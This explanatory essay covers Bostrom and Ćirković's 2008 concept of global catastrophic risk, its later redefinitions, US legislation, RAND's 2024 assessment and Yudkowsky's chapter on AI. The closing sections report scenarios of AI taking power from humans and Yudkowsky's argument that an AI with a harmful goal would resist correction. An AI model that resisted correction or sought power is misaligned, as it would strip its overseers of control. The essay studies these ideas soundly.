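# Global catastrophic risk: the category Bostrom and Ćirković proposed in 2008, and the place of AI in it

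## What the 2008 book means by a global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. This definition comes from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays from Oxford University Press on dangers including asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war, totalitarian government and artificial intelligence. Bostrom is a philosopher and Ćirković an astrobiologist, and both were then affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. They consider existential risks, which threaten human extinction or something comparably final, the worst kind of global catastrophic risk.

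The volume has 22 chapters in four parts. The editors' introduction precedes eight background chapters on matters common to many risks, including cognitive bias, insurance and cost-benefit analysis. Three chapters then cover risks from nature, five cover risks from unintended consequences and five cover risks from hostile acts. The editors warn that the last three headings are a convenience. An earthquake is a natural event, but its death toll depends largely on where and how well people have built their houses. The editors placed pandemics under unintended consequences because trade and travel do so much to spread them.

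A small literature on human extinction existed before the 2008 book. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996, and Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. The astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, and the American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. Rees wrote the foreword to the 2008 volume, and Posner wrote one of its chapters. Seth Baum noted in his 2009 review for *Risk Analysis* that the earlier works each had a single author, while the 2008 volume had 25 contributors.

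### Two markers and a gap

Bostrom and Ćirković concede that their term "lacks a sharp definition". They would not count a disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, as a global catastrophe. They would count one that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. They leave the definition vague between these two levels and see no need for a precise cut-off "at this stage".

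The upper figures are a thousand times the lower ones, in both deaths and dollars. Both pairs work out at a million dollars per death. In 2008, however, ten million people were about 0.15% of humanity, while ten trillion dollars was roughly a sixth of a year's world output. Relative to the size of the world, the bar for a purely economic catastrophe was therefore about a hundred times higher than the bar for a deadly one.

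In the book's introduction, the editors discuss a 2007 survey in which the World Economic Forum asked business leaders, economists and academics to rate a list of risks. They complain that several items were too poorly defined for anyone to interpret the answers, and write that clear definitions are an essential first step for anybody who wants to assign probabilities to risks or rank them. Their own category doesn't meet this standard, because the probability of "a global catastrophe this century" is much lower if the threshold is 10 million deaths than if it is 100,000. The loose definition did little harm when the task was choosing chapters for an anthology, but it became a problem once people wanted to measure the category.

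### The grid of scope and intensity

In addition to the markers, Bostrom and Ćirković use a qualitative scheme that describes the severity of a risk by three variables. The first two form a grid.

Scope is how many people, or other beings that matter morally, a disaster would affect. It can be personal (one person), local, global (a large part of the human population) or trans-generational (everyone now alive and all the generations that could follow). Intensity is how badly the disaster would affect each of them. It can be imperceptible (barely noticeable), endurable (significant, but not completely destroying quality of life) or terminal (causing death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life).

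Four levels of scope and three of intensity give twelve cells. The editors wrote the examples in the lower three rows of the table, including the question mark.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-generational | A barely noticeable loss to all later generations | **Global catastrophic risk:** a serious loss to all later generations, who can still live good lives | **Global catastrophic risk, and existential:** extinction, or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life |
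| Global | Warming by 0.001 °C | **Global catastrophic risk:** the Spanish flu pandemic | **Global catastrophic risk:** ageing? |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

Global catastrophic risks occupy the four cells at the upper right of the grid. The category excludes risks in the left-hand column, where intensity is lowest, however many people they affect. It also excludes those in the two bottom rows, where scope is narrowest, however severe they are. Existential risks occupy the top-right corner cell, where scope is trans-generational and intensity is terminal.

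The editors tentatively add a further level to each axis. The scope axis gains a "cosmic" level, for disasters that would also prevent any other intelligent life from arising in the part of the universe that events on Earth can influence. The intensity axis gains a "hellish" level beyond terminal, for conditions worse than death, such as permanent and extreme slavery.

The cells sort outcomes, so a single hazard can fall into several of them. According to William Napier's chapter on comets and asteroids, an object one or two kilometres across could disrupt civilization, while one of ten kilometres would have a good chance of ending the human species. The place of an asteroid impact in the grid therefore depends on the asteroid's size.

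The third variable, probability, would need an axis rising out of the page. By probability the editors mean a best judgement of how likely the disaster is, on the evidence now available. It is kept separate because it varies independently of the other two variables, and because multiplying it in too early would hide what the category is meant to pick out. A disaster that would kill 10 million people and has one chance in a thousand of happening in any year has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, the same as an earthquake that is certain to kill 10,000 people every year. Only the first is a global catastrophic risk. Baum accordingly describes the category as risks of the highest magnitude "regardless of their probability". Probability matters again when people decide which risks to work on. The editors concede that the risks with the widest scope need not have the greatest expected harm,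 since starvation, disease and small-scale violence have killed far more people over history than global cataclysms have.

### Existential risk as the worst cell

Under the 2008 definition, a risk is existential if it could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or leave that life permanently and drastically worse off than it could otherwise have been. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore qualify, even with billions of people still alive. Because the comparison is with what would have been possible, a population could live tolerably by past standards and still have lost almost everything once open to it.

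Bostrom and Ćirković give practical reasons for treating existential risks separately. Humanity cannot recover from an existential disaster, so it cannot allow even one. Societies learned much of what they know about fire, shipping and epidemics through trial and error, but they cannot learn about existential disasters that way and must take precautions before the first one. The historical record is also a poor guide because of an observation selection effect. Only survivors can collect the evidence, so people will always look back on a past without human extinction, whether such disasters are rare or common in the universe.

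The editors leave open how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a lesser global one. The answer depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist. Under theories that add up the good of everyone who will ever live, that weight is overwhelming, and Bostrom had argued in 2003 that following such theories means, in practice, minimizing existential risk. In a footnote, the editors acknowledge that these theories may give no guidance in an infinite universe, where no finite act can change the total.

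The editors produced the book partly to encourage serious study of existential risk, but they did not confine it to that subject, preferring "a broader foundation of systematic thinking about big risks in general". The book's contents support this choice, because someone who studied only existential risks would miss much of what determines whether a disaster becomes existential. In the chapter on social collapse, for example, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a permanently inhabited refuge, perhaps in a deep mineshaft, with enough people and supplies to repopulate the world. Such a refuge would not prevent any catastrophe, but it could allow humanity to survive some that would otherwise be existential.

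### What counts as "global"

The grid and the markers do not fit together well. In the grid, a global disaster affects "a large part of the human population". By the markers, 10 million deaths are enough to qualify, which is 0.15% of humanity and not a large part on any ordinary reading.

The editors' list of past global catastrophes shows the mismatch, because events qualify by the number of dead and geography has little to do with it. The list includes the An Shi Rebellion of 756–763, the Taiping Rebellion of 1851–1864 and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, all of them within China. It also includes the Nazi genocides, although the grid uses "genocide" as the example of a local harm, outside the category.

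Distinguishing the people a disaster affects from the people it kills closes the gap for the Spanish flu of 1918–1919, but not for the Taiping Rebellion, which left most of the world untouched. The flu virus infected a large share of the world's population and killed 2–3% of those who fell ill, at least 20 to 50 million people. Most of those affected suffered endurable harm, which is why the pandemic is in the middle column. In effect, a disaster qualifies in the book if it harms a large share of humanity or kills a very large number of people, and the second test decides most cases.

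The Black Death passes both. It killed perhaps a third of Europe's people and, on a common estimate, about a tenth of everyone alive.

Whether COVID-19 was a global catastrophe in the 2008 sense depends on which deaths are counted. Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from the disease from 2020 to 2023, which falls in the range the editors left vague. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths over the same years, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier trends. That is more than twice the 10 million deaths that would qualify under the book's definition, although it is fewer than three in every thousand people. The excess in 2021 alone was 10.4 million. Excess deaths are the better measure because they include people who died untested and people who died because hospitals could not treat them.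 Applying a threshold in deaths still requires a lot of estimation, since WHO has meaningful information on the cause of death for only about 12 million of the some 61 million people who died in 2023.

### Harms that are certain, and harms that may be impossible

When Bostrom and Ćirković wrote, infectious disease was killing about 15 million people a year, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. That toll exceeds the upper marker. They grant that one could call infectious disease an ongoing global catastrophe instead of a risk of one, and add that it would be perverse if the study of possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones.

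The case also shows that the markers don't specify what counts as a single disaster or the period over which to count deaths. In the book's figures, the five deadliest groups of infections each killed between 1.3 and 3.9 million people a year, so they passed 10 million only when combined. HIV/AIDS, at nearly 3 million deaths a year, reached 10 million in less than four years, and the editors think it would presumably qualify. But without a time limit, almost any persistent cause of death would eventually reach 10 million.

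Ageing is the extreme example. The editors attribute to it perhaps two-thirds of the 57 million deaths that occurred each year, or about 38 million. They write that ageing would top any list of global catastrophic risks if it were merely probable, and that its certainty is no reason to take it lightly. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 review by Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, calls the inclusion of ageing "perhaps controversial" and connects it with Bostrom's transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits. The review also cites the philosopher Karim Jebari's argument that research into extending life might intensify catastrophic risks.

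Measuring deaths against a baseline would settle the matter. Excess mortality counts only deaths above the trend, so ageing and long-established diseases contribute nothing because they are already part of it. This rule matches the everyday sense of "catastrophe" as a break with normal conditions. However, it also stops counting a disaster once it has gone on long enough, and the editors object to that kind of complacency about ageing. Their definition has no baseline, so the matter remains unsettled, as the question mark in the grid indicates.

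Particle colliders are a contrasting test case for the definition. Some people feared that high-energy collisions might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, a form of "strange" matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or a change in the state of the vacuum that would spread outward at nearly the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who wrote the chapter on the subject, finds all three exceedingly unlikely. Part of the case against them requires little theory. Cosmic rays often carry far more energy than any planned accelerator could supply, and they have struck the Earth, the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without any such effect.

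The real danger, then, is probably zero. Bostrom and Ćirković still include it as a subjective risk, one that exists relative to what people know, even if the disaster is in fact impossible. Wilczek's argument holds only if collisions in a machine do not differ from those in nature in some unknown way that matters, and physicists' models could contain an unnoticed error. The subjective risk remains as long as people cannot rule out these possibilities.

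Ordinary risks depend on incomplete knowledge in the same way as far-fetched ones. Suppose that no large asteroid will hit the Earth in the next million years. Nobody can know that without charting the orbits, and until then it is reasonable to treat asteroids as dangerous. When the book was published, the Spaceguard survey aimed to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across by the end of 2008. Each harmless orbit that astronomers plotted lowered the risk by adding to what they knew, without changing any asteroid's path.

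The definition sets no lower limit on how unlikely a catastrophe may be, because probability plays no part in membership and a subjective risk needs only some doubt. Membership in the category is therefore weak evidence that a danger deserves money or alarm. The editors rely on judgement at the next stage, which compares expected harm with expected benefit. They defend including chapters on very small risks by arguing that it can be useful to learn that a risk is small.

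### From loose markers to a tenth of humanity

Readers soon began to treat these figures as a minimum. Baum's summary defines global catastrophes as events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, "or more". The editors had written only that a disaster of that size would qualify, and had left some smaller disasters undecided, such as one that killed 3 million people. Baum's wording excludes them. Some later writing on AI risk went further and required both ten million or more deaths and serious damage to well-being, which excludes a purely economic catastrophe.

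Other scholars set a much higher threshold, which Sundaram and Mani trace to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation. Its definition, which ScienceAlert quoted when the report came out, covers events or processes that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact". A tenth of the population is now about 820 million people, roughly 82 times the 2008 book's figure.

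This threshold suits the word "global" far better, and it excludes most of the historical events on the list. The Spanish flu falls below it even at the highest estimate of 100 million dead, which Sundaram and Mani put at 5.4% of the world's population at the time. COVID-19's death toll is less than a thirtieth of the threshold. The Black Death is almost exactly at the threshold. Sundaram and Mani count it as a clear case and say it killed more than half the world's population, but that figure is closer to the upper estimates for Europe alone.

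Nuclear war, the best-known man-made catastrophe, is the hardest case to classify under the stricter definition. The 2008 book cites studies estimating that an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. Even the top of that range is about 4% of the 2008 world population. To reach a tenth, the war would have to kill several hundred million more people through economic collapse, or through famine in a nuclear winter, when soot in the atmosphere blocks sunlight. Whether nuclear war meets the stricter definition therefore depends on contested predictions about climate and harvests, unless it qualifies as having "comparable impact", a phrase as vague as anything in the original definition.

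Bostrom and Ćirković write that global catastrophes "have occurred many times in history". *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016), which also uses the 10% threshold, describes a situation that the present generation has never experienced directly. Historians can study many catastrophes of the kind Bostrom and Ćirković describe, but under the 10% threshold they have the Black Death and perhaps a contested collapse in human numbers after the Toba eruption some 75,000 years ago, so estimates of probability have to rest mainly on models and judgement. An estimate of the chance of a "global catastrophe" under one definition therefore cannot be used for the other.

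Sundaram and Mani regard both numbers as arbitrary, and neither has settled the debate. They report that in 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed raising the threshold to 25% of humanity, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades, to separate unprecedented disasters from ones people have already lived through. That definition at least gives a period over which to count deaths. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh had defined a global catastrophe without a number, as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. The US Congress also set no death toll in its 2022 statutory definition.

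The relation between existential risk and global catastrophic risk has also become less settled. Sundaram and Mani call existential risks a subset of global catastrophic risks, as the 2008 editors did. But the working definition Sundaram and Mani adopt limits global catastrophic risks to events that are less severe than existential ones and from which humanity could recover. Under this definition, existential risks, which occupy the corner cell of the grid, fall outside the category.

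## Why unlike dangers were put in one category, and who took it up

On the first page of their book, Bostrom and Ćirković raise the objection that its subjects seem to have as little in common as those of a volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They reply that many of the dangers work through the same causes, that people make similar mistakes when thinking about them, and that governments with limited money must choose between them. These three arguments do not all support the same list of risks.

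### Shared causes

Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars have different causes, but each could fill the atmosphere with soot or fine particles and dim the sun. Michael Rampino, who wrote the book's chapter on volcanoes, estimates that the Toba eruption cooled the land by 5–15 °C. Many survivors of any of these disasters would face failed harvests, so stockpiling food would help against all three. The editors note that world grain stocks would have lasted about two months in 2008, while a volcanic winter could spoil several growing seasons.

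Social disruption connects a wider group of risks. In his chapter on collapse, Hanson compares a disaster to a slip on the stairs, which is dangerous mainly because it can lead to a long fall. A judge whose life is in danger may take a bribe, thieves then expect to escape punishment, and people stop investing in anything that others might steal. A war, a plague or a terrorist attack could start this sequence.

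Hanson adds that the sizes of many disasters seem to follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by a fixed factor. Most of the expected damage comes from many small events if that factor is large, as for car accidents, but from a few enormous ones if it is small, as it appears to be for wars and plagues. Someone who prepares for a typical plague is therefore ignoring most of the expected harm from plagues.

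These links do not connect all the dangers in the book. The editors concede that Hanson's argument does not apply to particle accelerators, or to superintelligent AI as Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it in his chapter. In those cases people may be either completely safe or completely doomed, and a grain reserve would make no difference. Shared causes justify studying together the disasters that spread through climate, food and social order, but the editors need another reason to include the rest.

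### Shared errors

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also contributed the chapter on cognitive bias. One of his examples is scope neglect, the tendency to ignore the size of a problem when deciding how much it matters. Researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by a tenth.

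Yudkowsky argues that human extinction seems to put people into a different mode of thought, a "separate magisterium". People who would never hurt a child hear of a threat to everyone and reply that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

Other biases have the opposite effect. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The same error makes detailed disaster stories seem more likely than they are. Research on these biases therefore cannot settle whether people fear a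 given catastrophe too little or too much, but it does provide a list of checks for any estimate.

Ćirković's own chapter concerns the observation selection effect, which distorts the evidence before anyone begins to reason about it. A simple model gives a sense of its size. Let *P* be the probability that a certain disaster struck the Earth in the distant past, and *Q* the probability that humans would still have come to exist if it had. Given that humans do exist, the probability that they will find the disaster in their past is

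*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, the result is about 0.09. The disaster strikes half of all such planets, but only one in eleven of the populations that arise to study it will find it in their past. Anyone who estimated the danger directly from the record would understate it more than fivefold. As *Q* approaches zero, the record shows no disasters whatever their true frequency, so nobody can learn anything from it.

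This correction matters for recurring natural hazards that could have prevented humans from existing. The Moon's craters provide a partial check for impacts, because impacts there did not endanger our ancestors. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses have no long record for the effect to distort. Selection effects are therefore a reason to group only some of the book's risks. The psychological biases apply to all of them, but also to car crashes and pensions, so they are a weak reason for drawing the boundary where the editors did.

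### Choosing between risks

The practical argument is the strongest of the three. If specialists study each danger alone, the public and its experts may fixate on whichever one has caught their imagination, and may miss the harm that a precaution does elsewhere. For example, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push harmless ones towards it.

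In the chapter on public policy, Posner proposes a rough test for whether a society is neglecting a risk whose probability nobody can calculate. The test divides what the society spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. A government that spends $1 million a year to guard against a loss of $1 billion is behaving as if the annual odds were 1 in 1,000. If the real odds seem higher, the government may be spending too little. Posner concludes that the world spends too little on preventing several of these disasters, and he blames politicians' short terms and the temptation for each country to let others pay. Baum reports that the conclusion holds even under very weak assumptions about the dollar value of human survival.

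The editors caution that Posner's ratio is only a first approximation. It does not measure how much safety another million dollars would buy, which is what matters in deciding whether to spend more. NASA, for example, gave the Spaceguard asteroid survey about $4 million a year. Against a loss of $10 trillion, that implies annual odds of 1 in 2.5 million, while a common estimate for impacts by kilometre-wide objects is about 1 in 500,000. By this measure the survey looks underfunded by a factor of five, but it was already well on the way to finding most of those objects.

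A more basic objection is that many of these risks cannot be quantified at all. Bostrom and Ćirković agree that there is no rigorous way to give a probability for a biological terrorist attack within ten years, or for a global totalitarian regime within the century. They still regard it as "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks that suit rigorous methods, since this would exclude many of the largest. This is a good defence of studying speculative dangers, but a much weaker defence of comparing them with other risks, because including both in one book does not make an educated guess about AI comparable to a measured frequency of asteroid impacts.

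Baum also considers the objection that quality suffers when a project covers so much. He replies that researchers can only tell which risks are most pressing by studying them together, and that joint study exposes disagreements that separate communities would never notice, such as whether certain physics experiments should go ahead. However, his own review suggests that quality did suffer. He found that some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others, that several had missing references, and that there was no chapter on biodiversity loss or on methods for eliciting expert opinion.

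### Present harms and contested values

The editors did not want their subject to distract from disasters already under way. They point out that natural diseases had recently killed a million to ten million times as many people as laboratory accidents, bioterrorism and state weapons programmes combined. They also suggest that partial progress against ageing might save more lives than eliminating some of the book's risks entirely. They therefore propose to judge everything by what can be achieved and at what cost. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a separate category, because a funder who wants to spend money well should compare asteroids with malaria as readily as with supervolcanoes.

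The most thorough criticism from inside the field came in 2021, in *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge. They mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, a utilitarian concern with total welfare, and the view that the far future matters most. They argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built these values into the definition of existential risk. They also criticised the approach's methods, including arbitrary classifications of hazards and too little use of mainstream risk assessment, which treats vulnerability and exposure as seriously as the hazard. They feared that governments might use the prospect of extinction to justify dangerous emergency measures. They proposed separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, diversifying the field, and making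 its policy advice subject to democratic decision.

One reply is that concern about extinction does not depend on utilitarianism. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also bases it on duties to people alive now and to past generations. Cremer and Kemp could answer that Ord still defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's "potential", and people disagree about what that potential is. This objection applies less to the broader category of global catastrophic risk, because people can see ten million deaths as a catastrophe without a theory of the far future.

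The criticism of method is harder to dismiss. The editors stressed that disasters interact, but they gave thirteen chapters to individual risks, and only one of those chapters covers social collapse, which connects many of the other risks.

### A conference, three centres and a funder

The Future of Humanity Institute launched the book at a conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. A one-day workshop with policymakers followed on 21 July (Oxford Martin School, *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks report published*, 2008). The organisers asked conference participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers.

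| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
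| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

In the AI row, the median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which fits the book's all-or-nothing picture. The median for natural pandemics falls from 60% to 0.05% as the severity rises to extinction.

The 19% figure deserves little weight as a forecast, though people still quote it. The survey was informal, and those who answered had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered. They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and they warn of several likely biases, including unpacking bias, in which listing the separate ways something could happen makes it seem more probable. The survey is better evidence of what this community worried about in 2008. Weapons made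 by molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical method of building objects atom by atom, ranked level with AI as a cause of extinction.

Baum's review had described global catastrophic risk as "emerging as its own field of study", and he helped build the field. In 2011 he and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Researchers published about ten studies on global catastrophic or existential risk in 2010, and about 150 in 2023.

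The name "existential" reflects the Cambridge founders' main worry, which was technologies that might end the human species, though their centre also studies lesser catastrophes. The broader term, "global catastrophic risk", is useful partly because nobody can be sure beforehand whether humanity would recover from a particular disaster, so a centre that studied only existential risks could not tell exactly which cases belonged to it. The broader term also appeals to people who care mainly about those alive now. Baum argued in 2015 that many measures against catastrophe are worth taking for their present benefits, and that advocates need not persuade anyone to value the far future.

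Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, also adopted the broader name for one of its main portfolios. But its definition was closer to that of existential risk, covering events that could change humanity's course for the worse over the very long term. Its staff reviewed hazards including asteroids, geomagnetic storms and nuclear war, asking how much was at stake, how few others were working on the problem and how much additional money could achieve. They then concentrated on pandemics and advanced AI. This is probably the clearest case of someone acting on the editors' argument for comparing these dangers, though the ranking rested largely on judgement.

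Open Philanthropy became so important to the field that, according to Cremer, some scholars feared they would lose funding if they criticized its leading figures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now has separate funds for AI and for biosecurity.

The field has outlasted the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which helped to start it. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

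### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The term entered American law in December 2022. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had introduced the bill that June. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs took its examples of current risks from the Global Challenges Foundation, the Swedish body behind the 10% threshold. It also mentioned the abuse of AI as a possible emerging risk. The committee's version of the bill would have created an interagency committee under the President. Congress instead gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and passed the measure as part of the annual defence bill.

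Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The definition of existential risk is narrower than the 2008 one, since a permanent world tyranny could count only as a global catastrophe under Title 6. Congress therefore did not have to decide what humanity's potential is.

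The Act calls for a report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Under the U.S. Code, each report must include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and separate estimates for individual threats where these are feasible and credible. The department must also supplement federal emergency plans with a strategy for supplying food, water, shelter and other basic needs. This requirement applies to "catastrophic incidents" within the United States, which need not be global.

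### RAND's assessment

The department asked a research centre run by RAND, the American policy institute, to do the assessment. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It reviews unclassified literature on six hazards. For each, it considers deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", meaning the loss of such things as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. It includes the last three because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring society to a halt.

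| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One super-eruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that they occur; limited on global effects |
| Asteroids and comets | One impact causing global devastation in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
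| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4 °C | Good in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemics | No single figure; human activity raises it | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

They concluded that human activity had increased global catastrophic risk in recent years and would probably keep increasing it over the next decade, while the risks from volcanoes and space objects were steady or falling. They thought the risk from AI was rising but could not say by how much.

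Congress had asked for an estimate of the total risk, but Willis and colleagues did not set out to produce one. They considered reliable assessment possible only for volcanoes and space objects. They also rejected probability as the main basis for comparison, because the six hazards arise from such different processes that using it would "submerge more information than it would reveal". This is a serious problem for the argument that scarce resources require comparing risks. RAND instead sorted the hazards by geographic reach and quality of evidence, and recommended detailed plans where the evidence is good and research where it is poor. That helps an official decide what kind of work to do on each hazard, but gives less guidance on how to divide a budget among them.

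The team also tried to avoid the dispute over values. They set out the utilitarian case for protecting future generations and the objection that doing so sacrifices people alive today, and looked for measures both sides could accept, such as making communities more resilient. Cremer and Kemp had asked for risk analysis to be separated from ethics in much the same way.

The chapter on AI treats the technology mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, since it has no physical force of its own. Malicious users might get help with weapons, or AI systems in critical roles might pursue the wrong objective. The chapter considers it much less likely that a machine would launch nuclear weapons by itself than that a faulty warning system would persuade a human leader to do so. It also notes that knowledge is only one obstacle to a biological attack, because the attacker must still make the agent.

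They were more dismissive of AI taking power from humans. They found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years and described such scenarios as thought exercises. This is hard to reconcile with their own view that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain, since a lack of evidence doesn't justify confidence in either direction. They also cited a 2022 survey in which 559 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. They based their judgement on AI of GPT-4's generation, and much more capable systems have appeared since. The idea of AI as an amplifier has persisted, however. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, describes AI as worsening existing risks such as cyberattacks and the spread of weapons.

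There is little sign of further work under the Act. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA do not appear to have published the required emergency strategy or held the national exercise meant to test it. FEMA's future has been in doubt for much of this time. President Trump called for its dissolution in its current form in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). A council he set up to review the agency approved its final report only in May 2026. The next assessment of global catastrophic risk is not due until December 2033.

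## Artificial intelligence in the 2008 book

Bostrom and Ćirković place AI under "unintended consequences", alongside pandemics, climate change and particle colliders. They describe it as "not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk", and as a more controversial worry than pandemics. But they also call the development of machines more intelligent than people one of the main challenges to humanity's future, and arguably the main one. They add that if it went well, it could remove many of the other dangers in the book. The title of Yudkowsky's chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", reflects both possibilities.

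At the time, Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His chapter gives no date for advanced AI. He argues that a sufficiently capable machine would probably be disastrous unless its builders had worked out beforehand how to give it the right goal.

### From capability to motive

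Yudkowsky starts by warning about overconfidence. Astronomers have statistics on asteroid impacts, and physicists have a well-confirmed theory that could rule out a collider catastrophe, but nobody has either for AI. He thinks this makes AI more worrying, because many biases grow stronger when information is sparse. He also thinks AI research has a reputation for broken promises because people so easily believe they understand intelligence. The difficulty of the work doesn't explain the reputation, he argues, since building a star is harder still and astronomers never promised to do that.

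Yudkowsky blames much of this false confidence on anthropomorphism. People evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, and they do the same with things that are not human. In a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people who said that God could attend to many events at once retold stories as if God did one thing at a time. A separate group made similar but fewer mistakes about an imaginary computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth. Yudkowsky thinks human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, and that two AI designs might differ more than a person does from a petunia. Knowing only that something is intelligent is therefore almost no help in predicting what it will do.

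Yudkowsky describes a common mistake, which he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, of assuming that AI will do something because it could. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but to conclude that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, someone would also have to show that the machine would want to make them. People make the same mistake when they argue that AI will exterminate humanity or cure diseases because it could.

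Yudkowsky finds the same fallacy in the claim that safe AI is impossible because a machine that can rewrite its own code could remove any restriction. A person who does not want others to die would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder, and an AI with a benevolent goal would have a similar reason to keep that goal. This also means that an AI with a harmful goal would have just as much reason to resist correction.

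Because "wanting" is a human notion, Yudkowsky introduces the more general idea of an optimization process, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities and so steers the future. His example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. Natural selection is also an optimization process, although it has no mind.

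For Yudkowsky, the task is to choose a target for a particular AI rather than to predict what "AIs" will do. Civil engineers similarly choose a bridge design that they can show will carry the load, rather than try to show that bridges in general stay up. Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" for an AI built with specified, beneficial motivations, and for the knowledge needed to build one.

### Choosing the wrong target

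A project could fail because its builders chose a bad goal, which Yudkowsky calls philosophical failure. He imagines well-meaning programmers who build an AI to implement communism, or whatever political system they favour. Their choice combines a value judgement, that people should be happier and work less, with a factual belief that communism would bring this about. If they program in communism itself instead of the ends it was meant to serve, the AI has no reason to abandon it on learning that the factual belief was false. By contrast, programmers who thought the Sun went round the Earth could still build an AI that discovered the truth, if they taught it to reason from evidence.

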